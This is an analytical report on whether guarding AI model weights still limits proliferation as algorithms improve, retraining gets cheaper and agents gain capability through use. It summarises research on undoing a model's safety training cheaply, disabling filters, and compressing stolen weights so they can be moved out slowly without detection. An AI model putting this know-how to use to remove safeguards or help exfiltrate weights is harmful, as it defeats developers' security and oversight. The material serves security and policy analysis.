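# Does Protecting AI Model Weights Still Limit Proliferation If Capability Comes from Algorithms and Accumulated Experience?

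## What model weights are and why they became something to guard

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up an AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. AI developers and governments consider this file worth guarding because some models may help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and anyone who obtains the weights gains those abilities. Keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors is called non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.

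Guarding model weights limits proliferation as long as the weights are the hard part to get, which they mostly are at present. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. But guarding weights might stop far fewer people than it does now if capability comes to depend on other things, such as a new training technique, retraining that many people can afford, or what an AI system has learned while working.

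### How training produces the weights

A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a new number on. An incoming number has a large effect on the result if its weight is large, and almost none if its weight is near zero. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is gibberish.

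Training improves a model's weights by trial and correction. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very long list of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. This is almost literally true, because the finished model runs without the training text, the error calculations or most of the chips.

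This expensive early stage, pre-training, yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then makes it useful or skilled. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward when the result is good. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Like pre-training, post-training makes small changes to the weights, so the refusals are stored there too, and anyone who has the file can alter them.

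### What the file gives to whoever holds it

Most people use frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can log requests, filter out dangerous ones, block answers and close accounts, but only because every request passes through those servers.

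Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware sends no data to the developer. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that use and misuse are harder to monitor when weights are widely available than when people can reach a model only through an API or a website. Users who have the weights can also disable filters, which are separate programs placed around the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this trivial for an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download.

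Removing the refusals takes a little more work. Someone who has the weights uses the same procedure that put the refusals in, but trains the model on examples in which it complies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews the research on this, cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

The developer also cannot take the file back. After Llama, that model's predecessor, leaked in March 2023, Meta had little control over who could get it.

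*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists two things a thief still needs besides the file. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the numbers fit into, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Neither is much of an obstacle to a capable group. But NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests.

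### What else a capable system depends on

A control point is an asset or step that an actor needs and that someone else can withhold. An AI system has several possible control points, from the start of its development to its daily use, and its weights are one of them.

Developers need chips to train and run a model. They also need data, but they often don't have exclusive access to it, because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Finally, they need to know how to train the model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insight" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems or make them cheaper. This report calls them "methods" for short. If a better method lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the computing, each chip does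 the work of three. Researchers account for this with "effective compute", which is the training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Reinforcement learning also needs an environment, which is a simulated task with an automatic grader, where the model practises and earns rewards. An example is a piece of broken software with tests that pass only when the model has repaired it. Somebody has to build the task and a grader that is hard to pass without doing the task.

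Two more assets, the scaffold and the experience store, are added after training. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. As the agent works, it can save information outside its weights, such as notes, reusable code, descriptions of skills and records of failed attempts. Together these form its experience store. The store may be tiny compared with the weights file, but it may also hold information that no amount of general training would supply, like the quirks of one company's network.

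### How the weights became the asset to guard

By late 2023, at least one leading developer was treating its weights as a security priority. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of Clinton's working time. Clinton said Anthropic worried much less about losing intellectual property than about proliferation to criminals, terrorist groups or states. OpenAI said around the same time that it did not share the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. That autumn, a US executive order, which the next administration revoked, required developers of powerful models to report who possessed the weights and how the weights were protected.

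Some people in the field thought this effort came too late or aimed at the wrong thing. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that there was limited evidence that open models added risk beyond that of closed models and older technology. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that nobody could control the spread any more, since free weights were already in circulation and "people know how to train models". His first point was a weak objection to guarding frontier models, because the free models of 2023 were not the ones that worried Clinton, who agreed that they did not pose the biggest risks. His point about know-how has held up better, because guarding one model's weights achieves little if enough people can train a comparable model.

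RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, supplied the reasoning and vocabulary for focusing security on model weights. It gave two reasons for this focus. First, the weights are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model, so a thief can obtain them without the chips, data and research needed to produce them. Second, they are comparatively easy to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and few people need to read the whole file, so a company can require staff to work through an interface that resists copying. RAND thought the architecture was harder to secure because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more employees need to know it.

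The report then catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

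RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority of them. Defending well against one category does not protect against the others, so a company with excellent software security still loses its weights if someone bribes the right employee.

To define how much protection is enough, RAND sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). The table follows the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026.

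| | Attacker's operational capacity | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One person with some security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 can likely stop amateurs. |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider abuses existing access. | SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. |
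| 4 | A hundred specialists with state resources spend a year and up to $10 million. | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

The upper rows are better supported than the lower ones because RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Others have still adopted the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from May 2026, takes its name and its target from it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built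 a matching scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

RAND's report did not cover the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code, though it called that secrecy crucial to overall security. Leaving it out was reasonable in 2024, given the two reasons above, but both reasons reflect how AI development worked at the time.

### Three changes that would weaken the case

If progress came to depend on a few compact ideas, a leading developer's advantage would be something an employee could explain over dinner, and even perfect security for the weights would not protect it. Some important ideas in the field are that small. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. In February 2026 the AI researcher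 Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a miniature language model; *microgpt demystifying llms* quotes Karpathy's remark that "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The remark is fair about the core algorithm, but Karpathy's program learns only from a list of names. A frontier training run can need tens of thousands more lines of code, and much of what developers keep secret is how to make training work at that scale.

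Retraining could also become cheap, with or without any secret idea. Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a demonstration by Karpathy, a package that trains a small conversational model in four hours on eight rented chips for about $100. A twelve-hour run, at roughly $290, slightly outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is a very old capability, and no one could build a frontier model this way, but it does suggest that guarding weights preserves exclusivity only until others can afford to train their own.

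Distillation is a cheaper route that still depends on somebody else's model. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing access to the other model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. RAND had listed distillation among its 38 attack vectors, so even the weight-centred approach accounted for this kind of theft.

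The remaining possibility is that agents accumulate much of their capability in use. They could keep it in an experience store, in which case a thief who takes only the weights gets the agent without its experience. Or they could gain it through continual learning, where a model's weights keep changing as it works after release. A stolen file would then be a snapshot that grows increasingly out of date, and there might be thousands of diverging copies to guard instead of one. Today's systems have early forms of both. Agents commonly come with memory tools. Developers also update released models by further fine-tuning, and capabilities build up from one round to the next, though the developer decides when each round takes place.

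These changes need not arrive together, and the value of guarding weights depends on which ones do. A compact idea may need an enormous cluster of chips to carry out, so its theft would help only a handful of states and companies. Retraining may become cheap through methods that everybody already knows, which would leave no secret to protect. An agent may learn a great deal on the job but still be useless without the underlying weights, which were expensive to train. In that case the weights need guarding as much as ever, and so does the store of experience. The weight-centred approach would be weakest if all three changes produced an agent that starts with little knowledge and becomes capable through its work, using a short learning procedure that is cheap to run. The file that RAND's five levels protect would then hold very little at release, and most of what a thief might want would be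 in the procedure and in what the agent had learned since.

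## The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of copying it

The economic case for guarding the weights is that training a model has a large fixed cost, while copying it costs almost nothing. A thief has to take only one compact file, and the developer can't recall the copy. Few people would bother to steal weights if training were cheap, and a theft would do only temporary damage if developers could recall copies.

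### What the developer pays

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders work it out from the amount of arithmetic involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = N ÷ (P × u × 3600) × h

Here N is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, P is the peak number a chip can do per second, u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice, and h is the price of one chip for an hour. For example, a run of 10^26 operations could use Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 47 days to finish it. These inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu assume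 that utilisation mostly falls between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3, and across those ranges the same run costs between $120 million and $560 million.

Published estimates for real models are of the same order. RAND's 2024 report gave $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database, counting hardware wear and energy. By July 2026 the record stood in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. It roughly doubled each year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI found in an earlier study of 45 frontier models.

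But the final run is only the last step in developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs for models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research computing on work other than final runs (77% and 88% respectively).

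A thief avoids all of this spending. A company that trains its own model but is behind the frontier may avoid much of it too, because it can learn from publications and rumours which ideas work, instead of paying to rule out the ones that don't. Retraining a known model would then cost closer to $500 million than to $5 billion. The evidence for this is thin, however. If imitators save on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they caution that three companies are too few to settle the question.

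Company accounts give much larger numbers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Both quarterly figures include the cost of serving customers, so neither is a training cost, but they give a sense of how much money an outsider would need to compete with such a company across its whole business.

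### What it costs to copy the file

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second moves the file in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, it takes about 22 hours.

The weights of Kimi K3, a model released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026, would fit on a single 2-terabyte drive. The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company rounded to 4 bits (half a byte) each. Rounding normally makes a model somewhat less accurate, so Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according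 to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, presumably because some parts of the model use more bits.

A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, without rounding, they would take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Developers of closed models don't publish such figures. A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 10 trillion parameters, but this is an outsider's guess.

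| File | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| 10 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 10 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days |

Even the slowest case in the table takes about a fifth as long as a training run and needs one connection instead of 100,000 chips.

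After that, the copy is permanent. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Kimi K3 was a deliberate release, but it gives an idea of how quickly a model spreads once others have the file. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

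### Getting a large file out unnoticed

The times in the table are for a thief who can use the whole connection. But a terabyte leaving a server that normally sends out text is conspicuous, which is why RAND treated the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to send the file slowly, among ordinary traffic, which gives the defender more time to detect the theft.

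Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple model of this. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of completing a T-day transfer undetected is (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a 100-day transfer succeeds 37% of the time and a five-day transfer succeeds 95% of the time. A smaller file therefore saves the thief time and lowers the risk of detection.

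Brown and colleagues find that a thief can compress the weights much further than a developer would. A developer needs the compressed model to run well immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with some additional training, which costs far less than training from scratch. The researchers estimate that this could cut the time needed for a covert transfer from months to days.

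The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is less certain. The main experiments used models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3. The smaller model scored almost as well on a test of general knowledge after 16-fold compression. The larger one, which got less repair training, dropped from 70.5 to 65.5 on the same test even at the mildest compression setting. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models compress better, because they could restore the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model quite accurately, but they did not run full tests on the restored model. They also measured compression against 16-bit weights, so the saving would be smaller for a model already stored at 4 bits. Still, the size of the file now looks like weaker protection than it did in 2024, and a strict limit on how much data can leave the servers looks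 more important.

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that alter the weights. Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress made a difference of only 3% to 10%. Changing the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, gives limited protection because an attacker can undo much of the change. They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where a copy originated. It takes a fraction of a second to compute for one layer. The watermark survived further training in their test, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

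A watermark helps the developer prove a theft and find the leak, but only if somebody obtains the stolen weights and checks them. It doesn't prevent the theft itself, though it could deter a person who hopes to sell or publish the model. It would have little effect on a government that secretly keeps the file on its own servers.

### Four routes to the same capability

The cost gap explains why people would want to steal a model, but preventing theft may not stop them from getting the capability another way. An actor that wants a capability a closed model already has can take any of four routes, and will take the cheapest. The following comparison of these routes is this report's own.

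| Route | What the actor needs | What makes it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steal the weights | A way into the developer's systems, or a willing insider | Weight security |
| Retrain | Chips, data, methods and, for a frontier model, hundreds of millions of dollars | Limits on chip sales, secrecy about methods |
| Distil | A large number of the model's answers and another model to train on them | Monitoring and closing suspicious accounts |
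| Wait | Time, until someone releases an open-weight equivalent | Restraint by open-weight developers |

In symbols, and counting delay as a cost, the price of the capability is

C = min(C_steal, C_retrain, C_distil, C_wait)

Weight security raises only the cost of stealing a model (C_steal). It therefore restrains an actor only while retraining, distilling and waiting are each beyond that actor's means or too slow to be useful.

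A criminal group with $1 million, the budget in the third of RAND's five attacker categories, can't afford a frontier training run, and a model that it distils on that budget will probably fall short of the original. But it can wait for open-weight models to catch up. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months that October. Good weight security therefore delays this group's access to a new hacking capability by about half a year, which is worthwhile if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that the new model can find.

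A government with billions of dollars and plenty of chips can retrain the model itself, so weight security raises its costs and delays it but doesn't deny it the capability. A rival developer that already has an equally good model has little reason to steal the weights. Only rich governments and large companies can retrain now, but more actors will be able to as it gets cheaper.

The comparison is flawed because it covers only one actor at a time. If anyone steals a model and publishes it, nobody else has to wait any longer. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to do this because it would be admitting to the theft, but that activists who believe in open software might. So weight security can matter even against actors who would never attempt a break-in themselves, because keeping out the few capable thieves also keeps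 the model from the many people who would download it once it was published.

### What a thief still lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs other things to run it as a service, and the most expensive is hardware. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts. It uses only 16 of them, and about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, for each token, which reduces the amount of computation. But the choice of experts changes from token to token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible, which a home computer can't manage. The version of Moonshot AI's description page on Dell's model hub lists one compatible machine, a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips.

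Running a copied model is affordable for modest use. Most of the companies that hosted Kimi K3 in July charged $15 per million tokens of output. Use on a national scale would take far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, which few thieves, even governments, could match. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the largest AI data centre, which is in Tennessee. Banerjee concludes that a thief could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer would undercut it.

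How reassuring this is depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. An intelligence agency that wants to replace thousands of analysts needs many chips, but a group that wants help breaking into one company's network may need only a single server for a few weeks.

The thief may also have to work out how the numbers fit together. A weights file normally lists blocks of numbers with their dimensions, and often with descriptive names. From a file like that of Kimi K3, an engineer could probably read off the 93 layers and the 896 experts. But the dimensions don't show that the model uses 16 experts per token, or which mathematical function it applies between calculations. Contributors to a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, disagreed about how serious an obstacle this is. One suggested trying the standard functions until the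 output made sense. Another guessed that reconstruction could take anywhere from many months to millions of years of one person's work, depending on how many unpublished inventions the model contained, and recalled that Google's open Gemma model had been hard to get working properly even with a paper that described it.

The contributor who made that guess also thought theft of the weights alone unlikely, because a thief who can reach them can probably take important parts of the developer's code too. That seems right, since the code has to be near the weights for the model to run, and it makes the high estimates mostly irrelevant. However, someone who had only the weights would lack a good deal of help, such as the detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure that Moonshot released with Kimi K3 (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class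 Model*).

The scaffold around the model is easier to replace. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 show hardly any difference between scaffolds, although the company says the model works best with its own, Kimi Code. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, the model scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a third-party scaffold. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code. These are all general-purpose scaffolds, so the results don't measure how much a thief would lose by leaving behind an agent's accumulated notes and skills.

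Model weights contain little direct information about how the developer made them. Banerjee argues that a thief would learn the architecture but not much else about the research, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, the thief could try to get the information by prompting the model. The thief could run and fine-tune the stolen model, but would still need the developer's methods, data and chips to build the next one. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that is good at AI research would be the most valuable to steal, because it could help the thief make up for missing methods.

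## How fast a stolen model loses its value

A stolen copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while other people's models get better and cheaper. Both its value to the thief and the value of weight security depend on how long outsiders must wait before they can train or download an equally good model.

### The falling cost of matching a model

Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability halves at regular intervals. The cost of matching a model is then

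C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the cost of the original training run, t is the time since that run and h is the halving time. If h is eight months, two years contain three halvings, and a model that cost $100 million to train costs $12.5 million to match.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the eight-month figure from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, each scored on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. The team fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the year of publication. The effect of the year shows how much less computation a later model needs to reach the same error. In their median estimate, the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of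 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues measured the amount of computation needed, but the price of computation falls too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years. If the computation needed halves every eight months and its price halves every 24, the cost in dollars halves every six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6), and the $100 million model costs $6.25 million to match after two years. One of the paper's examples fits this reasonably well. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price, which is a halving about every seven months.

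The formula leaves out experiments and unreleased models. It also assumes that the imitator knows the best current methods. If the leaders keep their methods secret, an outsider's halving time will be longer than a leader's, so this secrecy also keeps the weights valuable for longer.

The table applies the formula to a $100 million model at three halving times, leaving out any savings from cheaper chips. The last two columns show how long until $10 million or $1 million is enough to match the model.

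| Halving time | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Wait until $10 million is enough | Wait until $1 million is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | $6.3 million | $0.4 million | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 8 months | $35 million | $12.5 million | 2 years 3 months | 4 years 5 months |
| 16 months | $59 million | $35 million | 4 years 5 months | 8 years 10 months |

A criminal group with $1 million might have to wait less than two years or almost nine, depending on a number that nobody has been able to determine precisely.

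### Which halving time applies now

Some newer work estimates a halving time close to eight months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and competition increased. To remove those effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was threefold a year, equivalent to the price halving every 7.6 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval for this rate of 1.54- to 6.75-fold a year, or a halving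 time of 4 to 19 months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with Ho and colleagues' eight months and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that works out at six months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is for training, one is for running a model and Amodei's is a guess. Training and running costs can fall at different rates. For example, a developer can spend more on training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run.

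Estimates that include more recent techniques show faster progress. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which has since improved a lot, for example through reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. In February 2026, Anson Ho published a new estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He put overall progress at about tenfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every 3.6 months. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

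*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate tracks the models that reached each level with the least training computation up to that point. This is close to what a would-be imitator wants to know, which is how little computation it takes to reach a level that others have already reached. But the overall rate depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels. Some of the models may also owe their efficiency to distillation, which works only while somebody offers a stronger model to learn from.

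There is also a good argument that the true rate for today's models is slower than the eight-month estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the historical gains. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut computation by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies by 2023.

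They trace most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The second was adopting a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. By their extrapolation, gains from 2012 to 2023 totaled 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year (a halving every 11 months), and these two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

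This matters for theft because leading developers have already made both changes. Someone who wants to match a 2026 model in 2028 can't save money by switching to transformers, since the original is probably a transformer too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only some of the sub-networks process each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't grow, because the design doubles efficiency at every size. On this view, the cost of matching today's models will fall slowly unless somebody finds another invention as important as the transformer, or data and post-training keep improving.

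Data and post-training will probably keep improving, and Gundlach and colleagues tested neither. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so they also had to extrapolate a very long way. Ho finds their argument plausible but thinks better training data explains a large part of recent progress, because capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computation.

The formula may also fail for small groups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a limiting case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only while the developer has enough computation to exploit them. Matching a frontier model would then require a minimum amount of computation, and a group with a few rented chips could never do it, however long it waited. The paper does not present this case as a description of how AI works. Ho and colleagues gave a similar but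 milder warning that their results are not evidence that a tiny model can match a huge one by using every modern technique.

Eight months is a sensible middle value, but it would be a mistake to base a security plan on it. The table's two-year cost ranges from $0.4 million to $35 million, which fairly reflects how uncertain these estimates are.

### How soon an open-weight model catches up

Most actors can get an equivalent of a stolen model from an open-weight release before falling costs let them train their own. If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months, the $100 million model still costs $71 million to match after four months. An open-weight equivalent tends to arrive at about that point, because a few companies can afford to train one and then publish it. The lag before an open-weight release is easier to measure than the halving time, because measuring it doesn't require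 estimating anyone's training computation.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the analysts took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

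Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the gap in days since a closed model first achieved an equal or higher score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Gaps for earlier releases were in the same range, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete.

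The lag in hacking matters more for non-proliferation, and it is a little longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. On a larger set of short hacking tasks, it was four months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

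The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The gap has not closed since. Barry's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

These lags limit how long even perfect weight security can delay a capability after a model's release. On current evidence, the delay is at most between two and seven months, and it is shorter for anyone who can retrain or distil the model sooner.

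The real limit is probably somewhat higher. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief could take one of those. If a developer keeps a model to itself for two months and an open-weight equivalent follows three months after release, security can delay outsiders by up to five months. Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. This gap is a reason to doubt the shortest estimates. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own index and suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for public tests.

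The limit also depends on companies continuing to give their best models away. If they stopped, or held back models with dangerous skills, small groups would have to wait for the cost of retraining to fall. If that cost halved every eight months, the group with $1 million would wait more than four years instead of a few months, and guarding the weights would be worth far more than it is today.

### Old models that can still do harm

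So far this section has discussed relative value, which is how a stolen model compares with the models others have. Relative value is what matters to a company that wants customers or a government that wants to lead in AI research. Absolute value is what the model can do, regardless of what else exists. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network can still do so after ten better models have come out, provided the network has not changed.

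Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training that bear on a stolen model's relative value. The "access effect" is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the leaders, gets more performance for the same money. Since the leaders spend the most, they reach each new capability first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Ho and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because they attribute 60% to 95% of the gains in their data to larger training runs and the rest to better algorithms.

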